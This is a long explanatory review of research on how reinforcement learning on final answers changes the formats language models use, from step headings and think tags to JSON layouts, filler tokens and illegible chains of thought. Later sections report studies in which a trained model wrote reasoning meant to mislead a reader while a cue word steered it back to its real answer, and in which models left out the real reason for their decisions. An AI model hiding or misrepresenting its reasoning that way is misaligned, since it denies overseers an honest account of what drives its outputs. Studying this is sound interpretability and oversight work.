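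That comparison establishes very little about scale. With only two sizes, it can't show whether the behavior appears gradually or at some threshold. Tang and colleagues also don't describe the hand-designed reward or say how often the smaller model used headings without it. Rerunning the same model with a different random seed might have given a different result.

The larger model was also much more accurate, scoring 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 training steps, while the smaller one scored 71.7% after 5,200. If headings tend to accompany long, successful solutions, a more accurate model will write more of them regardless of its size. A fairer test would compare how many headings the two models write when they are about equally accurate.

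The smaller model could still learn from the larger one's responses. The 104-billion-parameter base model scored 78.0% on AIME 2026 after fine-tuning on first-stage responses from the larger model, compared with 65.3% after its own first stage of RL. If those responses contained step headings, the smaller model had difficulty finding the format rather than using it.

### A language model as the reader

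To test readability, Tang and colleagues compared Ring-Zero's reasoning with that of four other models on 90 AIME problems. They had a language model, which they don't name, choose the more comprehensible of two responses, shown in random order, or declare a tie. Ring-Zero won most of its comparisons with each of the four. The researchers conclude that "human readers find" its reasoning easier to follow, although no human readers took part in the test.

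The judge was also told to prefer a response that was "clearer, better structured, or more reliable", so a response could win because of its headings even if they made the argument no easier to understand. Removing the headings from Ring-Zero's responses and repeating the comparison would show how much they contributed.

Brevity may also have contributed. On AIME problems that all five models solved, Ring-Zero used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as any other model. In one published comparison, it used 3,301 tokens, while GLM-5.1 used 39,192 and made several false starts. The judge was told not to favor responses for being shorter, but false starts make reasoning harder to follow. Ring-Zero had been trained through self-distillation on responses with redundant passages removed, which would make its reasoning more readable with or without headings.

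In two of the published examples, the response looks orderly but is confused. One is a problem about the probability that a bride enters a church, given that she steps forward for each of ten red roses and back for each of ten white ones, in random order. According to the first section of the published extract, she must reach position +10. That would happen only if the first ten roses were all red, which has a probability of 1 in 184,756. But the final answer is 10/11, which is the probability that she ever gets past her starting point.

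The other problem is to find the smallest possible total of the largest numbers in eight sets. The rule in step 4 is to give smaller numbers to blocks that belong to more sets, but the order listed there puts a block that belongs to four sets ahead of one that belongs to six. The response's answer, 499, comes from that order, whereas following the rule would have given 518.

A second test measured how much other models learned from Ring-Zero's responses. Llama-3.3-70B scored 74.5% after fine-tuning on 100,000 of them, compared with 70.0% for a version trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. Tang and colleagues attribute the higher score to the division into steps, but Ring-Zero was also much better at math than R1. Fine-tuning on the same responses with and without headings would separate the two explanations.

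### Phrases that keep changing

Counting phrases throughout training shows more clearly how RL changes the way a model organizes its reasoning. Wang, Xu and colleagues did this for several language and vision-language models in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They collected short phrases from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They classified tokens in these phrases, such as "let's try a different angle", as planning, and all other tokens, including calculations and most formatting, as execution.

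Early in training, the models quickly began predicting execution tokens with more confidence. In the Qwen models, the variety of planning phrases kept growing after that, and the responses became longer and more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B also improved at routine steps, but its range of strategies never widened, and its accuracy stalled and eventually fell.

To measure variety, Wang and colleagues used the entropy of the phrase frequencies:

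H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is each phrase's share of all planning phrases. Four equally common phrases give an entropy of 2 bits. If one makes up 97% of the total and the other three 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. A model that began writing "Step" headings everywhere could therefore have a lower entropy than before, so the rise in entropy doesn't show that headings became more common.

Planning is also hard to separate from formatting. The published list of planning phrases opens with the word "step" marked as a heading, and it includes "but", "so" and "now", which appear in all kinds of sentences. Removing a random 30% of the phrases hardly changed the entropy curves, so the trend doesn't depend on any one phrase, but that doesn't show that the phrases reflect planning.

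Zhao and colleagues' models settled on a single format, while these models used a growing variety of phrases. The two results are compatible, because a model can keep to one format, such as prose or numbered steps, even as it varies the strategies it describes.

Wang and colleagues also modified GRPO to favor the planning phrases, by increasing each planning token's advantage by 20% of its absolute value. An advantage of +1 becomes +1.2, and −1 becomes −0.8. If a step heading appears equally often in correct and wrong responses, its advantages would normally cancel, but now each pair of +1 and −1 leaves a surplus of 0.4. The method therefore acts as a small format reward for any heading on the list. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on MATH-500 from 83.0% with ordinary GRPO to 89.0%, but its effect on Llama varied from test to test.

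### Writing for a weaker partner

The most direct evidence that training on final answers can increase the use of headings comes from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model far smaller than Ring-Zero. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) trained it on competition mathematics in two ways. One was ordinary GRPO. In the other, the model took turns writing each response with a frozen copy of its original self, and a coin toss at each new word decided which of them would continue. Both methods rewarded only the boxed final answer and updated the model only on tokens it had written itself.

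Jiao and colleagues then had each trained model solve problems alone and compared its vocabulary with the original model's. After ordinary GRPO, the model used headings, bold labels and horizontal rules more often than the original. After tandem training, it instead used more phrases that connect one step to the next. A direct comparison of the two trained models showed the same pattern, and phrases for checking work were also more common after tandem training. Ordinary GRPO made "This gives" rarer than in the original model.

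A model with four billion parameters can start using more headings without being rewarded for them, which weakens the argument that this requires a trillion parameters. But Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions and write formatted answers before this RL training, so the experiment shows that RL can amplify the use of headings, but not that it can introduce them.

The extra headings don't seem to have been necessary for accuracy. Working alone, the two trained models had almost the same pass@4, 55.6% after ordinary GRPO and 54.9% after tandem training. When each alternated paragraphs with the original model, the GRPO model scored 52.4% and the tandem-trained model 54.7%. The GRPO model, which wrote more headings, therefore lost more accuracy when paired with the weaker original model, though the experiment didn't test whether the headings were the cause.

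Jiao and colleagues suggest that tandem training favors connecting phrases because the weaker model has to continue from whatever the stronger one writes. But they compared a tandem model from step 120 with a GRPO model from step 200, so the difference in training length could also explain part of the result. When they tested how well the original model could predict each trained model's text, GRPO's apparent disadvantage disappeared if they used its step-120 version. They don't report phrase counts for that version, so some of the GRPO model's extra headings may come from its 80 additional steps of training.

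## Tags that appear without being requested or rewarded

The origin of step headings is hard to trace because worked solutions so often contain them. Think tags are easier to trace, since a model is unlikely to write one unless earlier training taught it to. They are therefore a good test of whether training on final answers can bring out a tag that is neither requested nor rewarded. The main evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained hybrid models in a mode where the closing think tag has no use.

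### An empty think block

The models belong to the Qwen3 family. In thinking mode, the prompt ends where the model's turn begins, and the model writes an opening think tag, its reasoning, a closing think tag and the answer. In non-thinking mode, the template adds four tokens to the end of the prompt: the opening tag, a blank line, the closing tag and another blank line. The model therefore starts writing after an empty reasoning block.

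The model can still reason after the empty block, and released hybrid models do so to some extent. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 and found 63% accuracy with 11,394 tokens per response in thinking mode. In non-thinking mode, accuracy was 24% with 4,062 tokens per response, which is long for a direct answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the non-thinking mode of such models as "a softened form of thinking".

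### Training in non-thinking mode

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO, always in non-thinking mode. The reward was +1 for a correct answer on a line beginning with "Answer:" and −1 for anything else, so think tags did not affect the score. This is outcome-only training but not zero RL, because the released models had already learned both thinking and non-thinking modes.

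The researchers tested the models on 90 AIME problems, with two responses to each. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, still well below the 74% that the original model reached in thinking mode. Other measures moved toward thinking mode at all three sizes:

| Measure, before → after training | 8B | 4B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 2,700 → 7,200 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,500 → 4,700 |
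| Reflection words per response | 1.3 → 13.0 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 3.3 |
| Think win rate | 50% → 94% | 50% → 86% | 50% → 84% |
| Activation shift | 0 → 0.56 | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 0.21 |

Reflection words, such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me check", increased partly because responses grew longer. They also became more frequent relative to length, rising in the 8B model from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand tokens. In thinking mode, the original models wrote about seven or eight per thousand.

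The think win rate uses the original model, π₀, as a judge. The score of a response is the average, over its tokens, of

log π₀(token | thinking prompt, earlier tokens) − log π₀(token | non-thinking prompt, earlier tokens)

A higher score means the text is more typical of thinking mode. After training, the 8B model's responses scored higher than the original model's non-thinking responses in 94% of comparisons. Because this figure only counts which response scored higher, it doesn't show how far the text had moved toward thinking mode.

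The last row measures activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads. Zhu and colleagues had the original model read the same responses after each of the two prompts and took the average difference in activations at a middle layer, v. They then measured δ, the average difference between the trained and original models after the non-thinking prompt. The shift is

α = (δ · v) / (v · v)

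This score is 0 for the original model, and 1 if training moves the activations as far in the direction of v as switching to the thinking prompt does. The 8B model scored 0.56. Its activations also moved by 0.58, in the same units, in directions unrelated to v, so the move toward thinking mode was only part of what training changed.

### Scaling up the weight change

If training was moving the model toward thinking mode, going further in the same direction should make the resemblance stronger. Training had changed the 8B model's weights from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW. Zhu and colleagues multiplied that change by a factor c, without any further training:

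W = W₀ + c · ΔW

At c = 1, this is the trained model. The table shows the results for the model after 67 training steps, still in non-thinking mode:

| c | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Responses with the closing think tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8% | 7,700 | 0.0% |
| 1.5 | 57.2% | 10,500 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 69.4% | 14,200 | 19.4% |
| 3 | 72.2% | 19,200 | 50.6% |
| 4 | 61.1% | 24,700 | 53.9% |
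| 5 | 41.7% | 28,400 | 40.6% |

The tag appeared only after the researchers amplified the effects of training. The unscaled trained model never wrote it in 180 responses, though if the true rate were 1%, a sample of that size would contain no tags about one time in six.

When the closing tag appeared, the models used it much as they do in thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues found it in 443 responses across all the scaled versions, exactly once in each. Its median position was 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in thinking mode. The text after it most often began "To solve the problem, we are given", which is also the most common start to a final answer in thinking mode. None of the responses contained an opening tag, so the models were closing a block that the prompt had already closed.

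Qwen3 probably returned to a sequence it had learned for thinking mode, in which it reasons, closes the block and then writes up a clean solution. Random damage to the weights would be unlikely to put the tag in the right place and follow it with the right kind of text. Because Qwen3 already knew the format, the experiment provides no evidence that a model would invent such a tag.

It may seem odd that tripling a change can bring out something that was invisible before. But a small change in the weights alters a token's log-odds roughly in proportion, and log-odds can rise a long way before anyone sees the token. Suppose the closing tag has log-odds of −12 at the end of the original model's reasoning, and training adds 4:

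| c | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0.0006% |
| 1 | −8 | 0.03% |
| 2 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |

In this invented example, training makes the tag more than fifty times as likely, yet it would still almost never appear in 180 responses. The measured rates rise less steeply. Researchers could check the explanation by measuring the tag's probability in the unscaled model at the points where its reasoning ends.

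Accuracy peaked at 72%, just below thinking mode's 74%, as one would expect if training mainly reactivated thinking mode. The token limit may also have lowered accuracy, because 18% of responses at c = 3 reached it before finishing. Zhu and colleagues tried the scaling factors on the same 90 problems, which makes the best one look slightly better than it would on new problems.

Scaling had an even larger effect on an earlier checkpoint. After 15 steps, the model's accuracy was 19%, but multiplying its weight change by seven raised this to 68%. The activation shift was then 0.96, almost the same as for the 67-step model at c = 2, and both versions wrote the closing tag in 19% of responses, although the weight change was almost twice as large in the 15-step version. The tag therefore seems to depend more on how far the activations had moved toward thinking mode than on the size of the weight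 change, but one matched pair can't establish that.

### Exchanging activations

Large values of c produce models that never occurred during training. To examine the trained model, Zhu and colleagues swapped part of its activations with those of the original model. To choose which part, they ran the original model on the same text after each of the two prompts. At each layer, they selected eight directions out of 4,096: the average difference in activations between the two prompts, and the seven directions that captured the most remaining variation in that difference.

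One model then wrote a response while the other read the same tokens. At every layer except the last, the software replaced the writer's activations in those eight directions with the reader's:

h_writer ← h_writer + QQᵀ(h_reader − h_writer)

Here h is a model's activations at one token and layer, and the columns of Q are the eight directions. The exchange does not affect any other directions.

The original model answered 34 of 180 attempts correctly in this experiment and the trained model 74, a gain of 40. The researchers measured how much of this gain disappeared when the trained model received the original's activations, and how much the original gained from the reverse exchange:

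| Eight directions exchanged | Gain removed | Gain transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the two modes | 75% | 50% |
| Greatest variation in non-thinking activations | 22% | 25% |
| Random | −3% | 10% |

The 75% result is fairly convincing because it represents 30 correct responses, compared with 9 for the control, which used the directions of greatest variation. The researchers also chose the number of directions and the layers before seeing any test results. The exchange also reduced the trained model's reflection words from 13.0 to 3.9 per response. The transfer result is weaker because it produced 20 extra correct responses, compared with 10 for the same control, and that difference could be due to chance.

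### The heads that read the empty block

The two prompts differ only in the four tokens of the empty block, and information about those tokens can reach the response only through attention. A model has many attention heads, each of which weights the earlier tokens differently. About 90% of the heads in these models give the empty block less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads give it 10% or more.

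Zhu and colleagues blocked attention to the empty block in the 5% of heads that attended to it most, using the original 8B model before they trained it. With the same prompt, the activations moved 0.78 of the way to thinking mode, and the gap between the two modes' next-token predictions shrank by 72%. Blocking the same number of random heads moved the activations by only 0.03 and closed 3% of the gap. The 4B and 1.7B models gave similar results, with shifts of 0.88 and 0.66.

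Reinforcement learning appears to act through the same heads. Copying the output of a single head from the trained 8B model into the original reproduced 44% of the shift that training had caused. The effects of different heads overlap, so their percentages don't add up to 100%. In all three model sizes, the three most influential heads were among the 5% of heads that attend most to the block. One plausible explanation is that training weakened the signal the empty block sends to the rest of the network.

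These tests used recorded text, and the models didn't write anything. The results show how the models' internal state and predictions changed, but not whether a model with blocked heads would write a closing tag or solve more problems.

### Why correct answers favor thinking mode

The reward doesn't depend on mode, so something about the correct responses must push the model toward thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 256 training questions from the original 8B model, all in non-thinking mode, and divided them into groups of five as in training. Within a group, the correct responses resembled thinking mode slightly more than the wrong ones did, ranking an average of 3.0 percentile points higher on the judge's score.

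Even a difference this small can give the updates a consistent direction. To test this, the researchers took a single gradient step from the original model, using the sampled responses with different weights:

| Weight given to each response | Change in activation shift |
|---|---|
| Its GRPO advantage | +0.0075 |
| Its advantage, correct responses only | +0.0072 |
| Its advantage, wrong responses only | +0.0057 |
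| Advantages shuffled within each group | −0.0022 |
| The same weight for every response | +0.0006 |

Training on the model's own responses with equal weights barely moved the activations, so that training alone is not enough to cause the shift. The direction depends on which responses get positive advantages and which get negative ones. The shuffled result was about 30% as large as the real effect, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

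A change of 0.0075 is tiny, but 75 changes of that size would add up to the full shift of 0.56. The run had 67 training steps, with four weight updates in each.

This resembles the competition between two formats in which the more accurate one spreads, except that here the model has two styles that differ by degree rather than two separate layouts. The more reflective style is correct slightly more often, so training favors it. That explains the drift toward thinking mode better than it explains the tag, which probably becomes more likely only because the model learned it together with that style.

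### A second family of models

All these results come from Qwen3, and most of the accuracy tests used 180 responses. *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) tests the general effect on a larger scale, with 16 responses to each of 120 competition problems. It covers Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, a hybrid model from a different family. After GRPO in non-thinking mode, MiniCPM's accuracy rose from 18.0% to 43.6%.

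Liu and Honavar took the difference between the original model's average activations in each mode, at one layer, as a single direction. As each trained model wrote, they subtracted its movement along this direction. This removed 42% to 79% of the accuracy gain across nine checkpoints that had improved and moved toward thinking mode, and about half of the gain for GRPO. Using a random direction instead left accuracy essentially unchanged.

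The leak therefore isn't limited to Qwen3, but its size depends on how researchers measure it. Zhu and colleagues removed 22% of the gain by exchanging only one direction, which they computed by comparing activations on the same text after two prompts. Liu and Honavar compared activations on different texts, so their direction also captures differences in what the model writes, which may be why it accounts for more of the gain.

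Adding the direction to the original Qwen3-8B, without any training, raised its accuracy from 17.8% to 45.1%. The best GRPO checkpoint reached 47.2%. However, the steered model used 14,587 tokens per response and the GRPO model used 9,293, so training had also made the reasoning more concise. One likely cause is that the GRPO runs limited responses to 8,192 tokens.

Zhu and colleagues found something similar when they steered the original 8B model until it used about as many reflection words as the trained one. Its accuracy was only 29%, compared with 43% after training, so reinforcement learning must have done more than make the model reflect more often. The remaining gain could come from a skill that training added, or from thinking-mode behavior that the steering directions missed.

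Liu and Honavar measured the resemblance to thinking mode by counting words such as "wait" and "perhaps". The evidence about the closing tag still comes only from Qwen3-8B.

### A tool tag that comes back

A different kind of tag returned during the training of a video model. *ParaVT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about long videos by calling a tool that cuts out short clips. The model was first fine-tuned on examples that put each call inside a tool-call tag, which its chat template already used. During the reinforcement learning with GRPO that followed, just under 4% of rollouts contained a tool-code tag that the examples had not used.

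Yang and colleagues tried to replace the inherited tool-call tag by fine-tuning a version of the model on the tool-code tag. During reinforcement learning, that version still wrote the tool-call tag in 5.4% of rollouts and the tool-code tag in only 1.8%.

The reward was the sum of an accuracy score, a format score covering the think, tool-call and answer tags, and a small bonus for well-formed tool calls, so this was not outcome-only training. In the second experiment, the reward may therefore have favored the inherited tag directly. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they changed the reward or the prompt to match the new tag.

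The first experiment is cleaner in this respect because the tool-code tag earned no bonus, but its prompt still named the tag in an instruction not to use it. A clean test would leave the competing tag out of both the prompt and the reward.

Two other observations suggest that the tags come from earlier training. The fine-tuned model wrote the correct layout when it always took the most probable token, but often broke it under the random sampling that GRPO needs. Fine-tuning had apparently made the old alternatives less likely without removing them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had inherited a much weaker tendency to call tools, kept the taught format almost perfectly under the same training but never called the tool. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of that tendency.

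Yang and colleagues suggest that the number of tokens also matters. The tool-call tag is a single token in the model's vocabulary, while the tool-code tag takes several, and they argue that reinforcement learning strengthens a single token more efficiently. They also note that the model fine-tuned on the tool-code tag wrote tool tags of any kind in fewer rollouts, 7.2% compared with 14.4%.

A longer tag does have more chances to go wrong. If each of four tokens has a 90% probability, the whole tag comes out correctly only 66% of the time. It is less clear that a longer tag learns more slowly, because rewarding it strengthens all four tokens at once. Suppose each token has its own adjustable log-odds and a probability of 32%, so the whole tag has a probability of about 1%. For a small learning rate η and an advantage of 1, one rewarded example raises the tag's log-probability by about

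4 × (1 − 0.32)² · η = 1.85η

For a single-token tag with a probability of 1%, the increase is (1 − 0.01)² · η, or 0.98η. In this simplified case, the longer tag improves faster.

The model's existing habit of using the tool-call tag explains the result at least as well, since brief fine-tuning on another tag may not have overcome it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could teach a model two tags it had never seen, one stored as a single token and the other split into several, with the same number of examples of each.

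## Whether the format itself improves the answers

The closing think tag came back in Qwen3 without anyone rewarding it, but those experiments don't show that the tag made any answer better. "The format helps the model reason" can mean three different things, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The intermediate text helps | Remove the text and make the model answer at once |
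| The arrangement of the text helps | Keep the content and change the layout |
| The particular markers help | Keep the layout and replace the markers |

If a solution contains the line "Step 1: 18 ÷ 12 = 1.50", deleting the line tests whether the final answer depends on the result of the division. Moving the division into the middle of a paragraph tests whether the layout matters, and changing "Step 1" to "Part A" tests whether the marker matters.

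The timing of the change also matters. A model that has always trained with "Step 1" may do worse with "Part A" only because the label is unfamiliar. To find out whether one label is better, researchers would have to train a separate model with each.

### Removing the text

According to theory, a model cannot solve some problems without intermediate steps. Testing whether the format helps by removing it is harder than it looks, because the model may write its reasoning elsewhere.

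Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave four models 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset and varied the form of the response. Some prompts asked for JSON, a machine-readable format that stores information in named fields. The simplest version had only an answer field. The full version had fields for the known values, the approach, and each step with a check, among others.

| Form of the response | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
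|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 92.3% | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| JSON, answer only | 91.7% | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| JSON, one field for reasoning | 95.7% | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| JSON, separate steps | 93.7% | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| JSON, full version | 93.0% | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

GPT-4o's score fell 39 points when the JSON had no field for reasoning and recovered fully when Fan added one. The other models scored about the same or slightly lower when the JSON held only the answer. They may have solved these problems without writing out the steps, or written the steps outside the JSON.

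A stricter version of the test forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a function call, with no text before it. Accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

### JSON against matched prose

The full version of the JSON did the most damage, but its prompt was also more than twenty times as long as the request for free text. Fan therefore wrote a control prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. On the same 100 problems, averaged over three runs, the results were:

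| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | — | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

For Haiku, the longer instructions account for 8 points of the loss, and the change from prose to JSON accounts for another 28. Fan argues that tracking brackets, quotation marks and fields competes with the mathematics for the model's limited capacity. A model with enough capacity, such as Sonnet, can do both.

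Most of Haiku's loss came from the 2,048-token response limit, which 49% of its JSON responses hit. With a limit of 8,192, Haiku's accuracy with JSON rose to 84.0%, still 4.7 points below the short prompt but slightly above detailed prose. So there is no clear evidence that the layout lowered Haiku's accuracy once it had room to finish.

GPT-4o-mini provides better evidence that JSON itself lowers accuracy. None of its responses hit the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its accuracy with JSON only from 34% to 36%. Even for this model, JSON with a single reasoning field lowered accuracy by less than a point. The extra fields caused the drop, which mostly disappeared when Fan had the model reason freely first and then convert its solution to JSON. Accuracy was then 56.7%, compared with 37.4% when the model did both at once.

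The result for Sonnet is less secure than it looks in the tables. When Fan later repeated the full-JSON condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider served the model, but a general fault should also have lowered Sonnet's scores in the other conditions, and those stayed the same. Anthropic's stronger Opus 4.7 also did slightly worse with JSON on 133 AIME problems, at 91.0% compared with 96.2%, though the net difference of seven problems could be due to chance.

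Matching the prompts also doesn't guarantee that the responses have the same content. Fan examined 81 cases where a model was right in free text and wrong with the full JSON. In 30 of them, the model had left out part of the reasoning. Because the layout changed what the model wrote, these experiments measure the effect of requesting a layout more than the effect of the layout itself.

### One thought per paragraph

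In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) came closer to holding the content fixed. They tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families, on six sets of mathematics, science and common-sense questions. They prompted the models to write one step per paragraph, with a single observation, calculation or deduction in each.

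When the final answer was wrong, the researchers gave the model its own solution and asked it to find the first mistake. In one condition, the solution was shown as numbered paragraphs, and the model replied with the number of the faulty one. In the other, the software joined the same paragraphs into continuous text, and the model quoted the faulty passage. In both conditions, the software then deleted everything from that point on, and the model tried again from what was left.

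Across the eight models, the remaining text was free of errors in 36% to 90% of cases with numbered paragraphs, compared with only 17% to 67% with continuous text. Starting from error-free text made the second attempt 2.7 times as likely to succeed, and the method corrected 34% more wrong answers with numbered paragraphs than with continuous text.

A model could get a perfect score for clean starts by always naming its first step as the mistaken one, but the larger models mostly named the right step or one close to it. The right step is the one that three Claude models agreed on, or the median of their choices when they disagreed. Picking a number may simply be easier than quoting a passage, which makes the comparison less convincing. Numbering the sentences of the continuous text would show how much the paragraph breaks contribute.

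These gains also depend on someone telling the model that its answer is wrong. When the models had to judge that themselves, the basic method corrected 10.8% of wrong answers and made 3.9% of correct ones wrong. If half of 100 answers started out wrong, it would fix about five and spoil about two.

The two sets of results are fairly easy to reconcile. Fan measured the accuracy of a first attempt, which a layout can lower because the model must produce it while solving the problem. Samanta and colleagues measured what happens after that attempt, when boundaries help because the model and the software need to refer to a particular step. Paragraph breaks also add almost nothing to what the model must write, unlike a form with many fields.

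Neither result is much reason to expect outcome-only training to favor headings, since a model in an ordinary rollout gets one attempt and no software sends it back to a numbered step. A model that rereads its own work within a single response might benefit from having the steps marked, but neither experiment tested that.

### Changing the markers

Fan's comparison of JSON with XML is close to a test of the markers alone. Both prompts specified the same fields, but JSON marks them with braces and quotation marks, and XML with pairs of tags. Three of the models scored within a point of each other on the two formats. Haiku scored 6 points higher with XML, but so many of its JSON responses were cut short that the gap may be weak evidence of any effect from the markers.

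But training can give a marker a new function. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained Qwen3-235B with a reward for answering correctly while writing reasoning that would mislead an untrained copy of the model. In one strategy that emerged, the model stated the correct answer early, wrote a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argued for a wrong conclusion. The untrained copy followed the argument, while the trained model used the cue word to return to the first answer. The reward was deliberately perverse, but the result shows that a word's usual meaning can be a poor guide to what a trained model does with it.

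### Text that outlasts its use

A format can also become more common even if it does not improve the answers by the end of training. Every token in a rollout shares one advantage, so training makes a successful response's useless sentences more likely along with its useful ones. Researchers call the useless leftovers "vestigial reasoning," by analogy with organs that have lost their function through evolution.

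The standard example is a model that approves or denies loan applications and is rewarded according to a hidden rule, such as approving Canadian applicants and denying American ones. Early in training, responses that mention an applicant's nationality are more likely to reach the rewarded decision, so they become more common. Meanwhile, the model also learns to reach that decision without mentioning nationality. Once it can do that, mentioning nationality no longer affects the reward.

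The earlier equation for two competing formats shows why the model then keeps writing the text. If p_A is the accuracy with the text and p_B is the accuracy without it, the pressure to write the text falls to zero once p_B reaches p_A, but training does not push the model to stop writing it.

When researchers made a trained loan model answer without writing any reasoning, it made mostly the same decisions and was slightly less accurate. The reasoning had become largely unnecessary, at least for a task simple enough to do in one step. In a long mathematical solution, some of the text must be necessary.

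Vestigial text can also be misleading. Suppose the hidden rule is to approve only applicants whose net income is below zero. A base model that mentions income will usually treat a high income as a reason to approve, which lowers its reward under this rule. Responses that leave income out therefore get higher rewards, and training reinforces them even as the decisions come to depend on income. The model ends up omitting the real reason for its decisions, although it never had an incentive to hide it.

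One reply is that a penalty on length would remove such text. If each token costs c and the text takes L tokens, the pressure becomes proportional to

p_A − p_B − c · L

With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, training would keep a 500-token passage only if it raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. It would remove a useless passage, but also one that raised accuracy by 3 points. The discount in Hanna and Corrado's model, which favors policies that stop thinking, works in much the same way.

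People who oppose a length penalty point out that it would probably lead the loan model to write nothing, whereas its old reasoning at least preserves some evidence of what it used to consider. They also worry that a penalty would encourage models to pack more meaning into fewer words, in ways readers can't follow. Others think longer text is the greater risk because it has more room for hidden information. In any case, a reward with a length penalty no longer depends only on the answer.

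Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B two grade-school problems at once. They rewarded it for its answer to the second problem and penalized it if its reasoning about the first contained anything relevant to the second. The trained model got 96.5% of the second problems right. Accuracy fell to 94.4% when the researchers deleted the reasoning about the first problem. Replacing all of that reasoning with one random token restored the full accuracy, so the model needed something in that position, but the content didn't matter.

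### Counting to a hundred before answering

That result raises the more general question of whether meaningless text can help a model answer. Baherwani and colleagues tested this with filler tokens, which were fixed sequences such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a list of animals. They put the same sequence before every answer, so it contained no information about any particular problem, and they prevented the models from writing ordinary reasoning.

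Claude Opus 4.5 answered 81.8% of four-digit multiplications correctly after counting to 100, compared with 71.8% without counting. Most of the other 12 models also improved, though four, including Qwen3-235B, showed no gain or got worse.

For Qwen3-235B, the benefit of filler depended on which of 17 kinds was used and on the rest of the prompt. The kinds that did the most harm with no worked examples tended to help the most with five or ten, and vice versa, which makes it hard to explain the benefit by what the words mean. Extra computation can't be the whole explanation either, because in one setting filler still helped when it was blocked from attending to the question.

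They then trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Each prompt contained ten examples with randomly chosen kinds of filler, and the model wrote its own filler before answering. On multiplication, it settled on the NATO alphabet, colors and fruits within about 30 steps. It also produced new sequences, including lists of cities and shapes. On multi-step arithmetic, its choice of filler was still changing late in training.

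These strong preferences improved the model's answers very little. With filler, its pass@8 on multiplication was only about one percentage point higher than without it, and its pass@1 barely improved. Filler gave no lasting advantage in tests after training.

Pass@8 can rise while pass@1 stays the same if a model's attempts become more varied. Suppose a model always solves one question and never solves another. Its average pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50%. If it solves each question half the time, pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@8 is over 99%. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler lets the model consider several candidate answers internally, but more varied sampling alone would explain the result.

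The experiment isn't a pure case of vestigial text, because the researchers applied advantages only to the answer tokens. Training changed the filler indirectly, through the weights that produce both the filler and the answer. A model can therefore become much more likely to produce a particular sequence even when the update doesn't directly reinforce it and it has almost no effect on accuracy. Training could make a heading more likely in the same way.

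### Reasoning that nobody can read

Answer rewards don't reliably produce readable reasoning, even though Ring-Zero's orderly steps might suggest that they naturally select for it. The best-known evidence is *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which covers 14 models. It reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from Qwen's developers, often mixed random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models were more legible. The problem was worse on harder questions and in larger models of the same type.

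The paper also reports that cutting the reasoning off at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, and concludes that the illegible parts probably help. But the cut also shortened the reasoning, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model used the illegible text. A fair comparison would remove an equal amount of legible text. A later test on QwQ gave the model complete passages of reasoning to answer from. Less legible passages led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after the researcher controlled for length.

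A more basic problem with the findings about R1 is that a rerun produced much more legible reasoning. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist used the paper's code and the same 100 graduate-level science questions, but ran the model on a different company's servers. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No response scored above 5, whereas the paper had reported scores above 7 for 29% of responses.

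R1 was also more accurate on the new servers, where 28.8% of its answers were wrong, compared with 40.3% on the original ones. On the questions that had produced the most illegible reasoning, the error rate fell from 78% to 48%. The most likely explanation is that the original company had set the model up badly, so it sometimes produced nonsense. The paper's author, who posts as Jozdien, accepted that faulty setups had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. He still thought that the models made some use of the illegible text, and that the QwQ results were less likely to depend on the provider.

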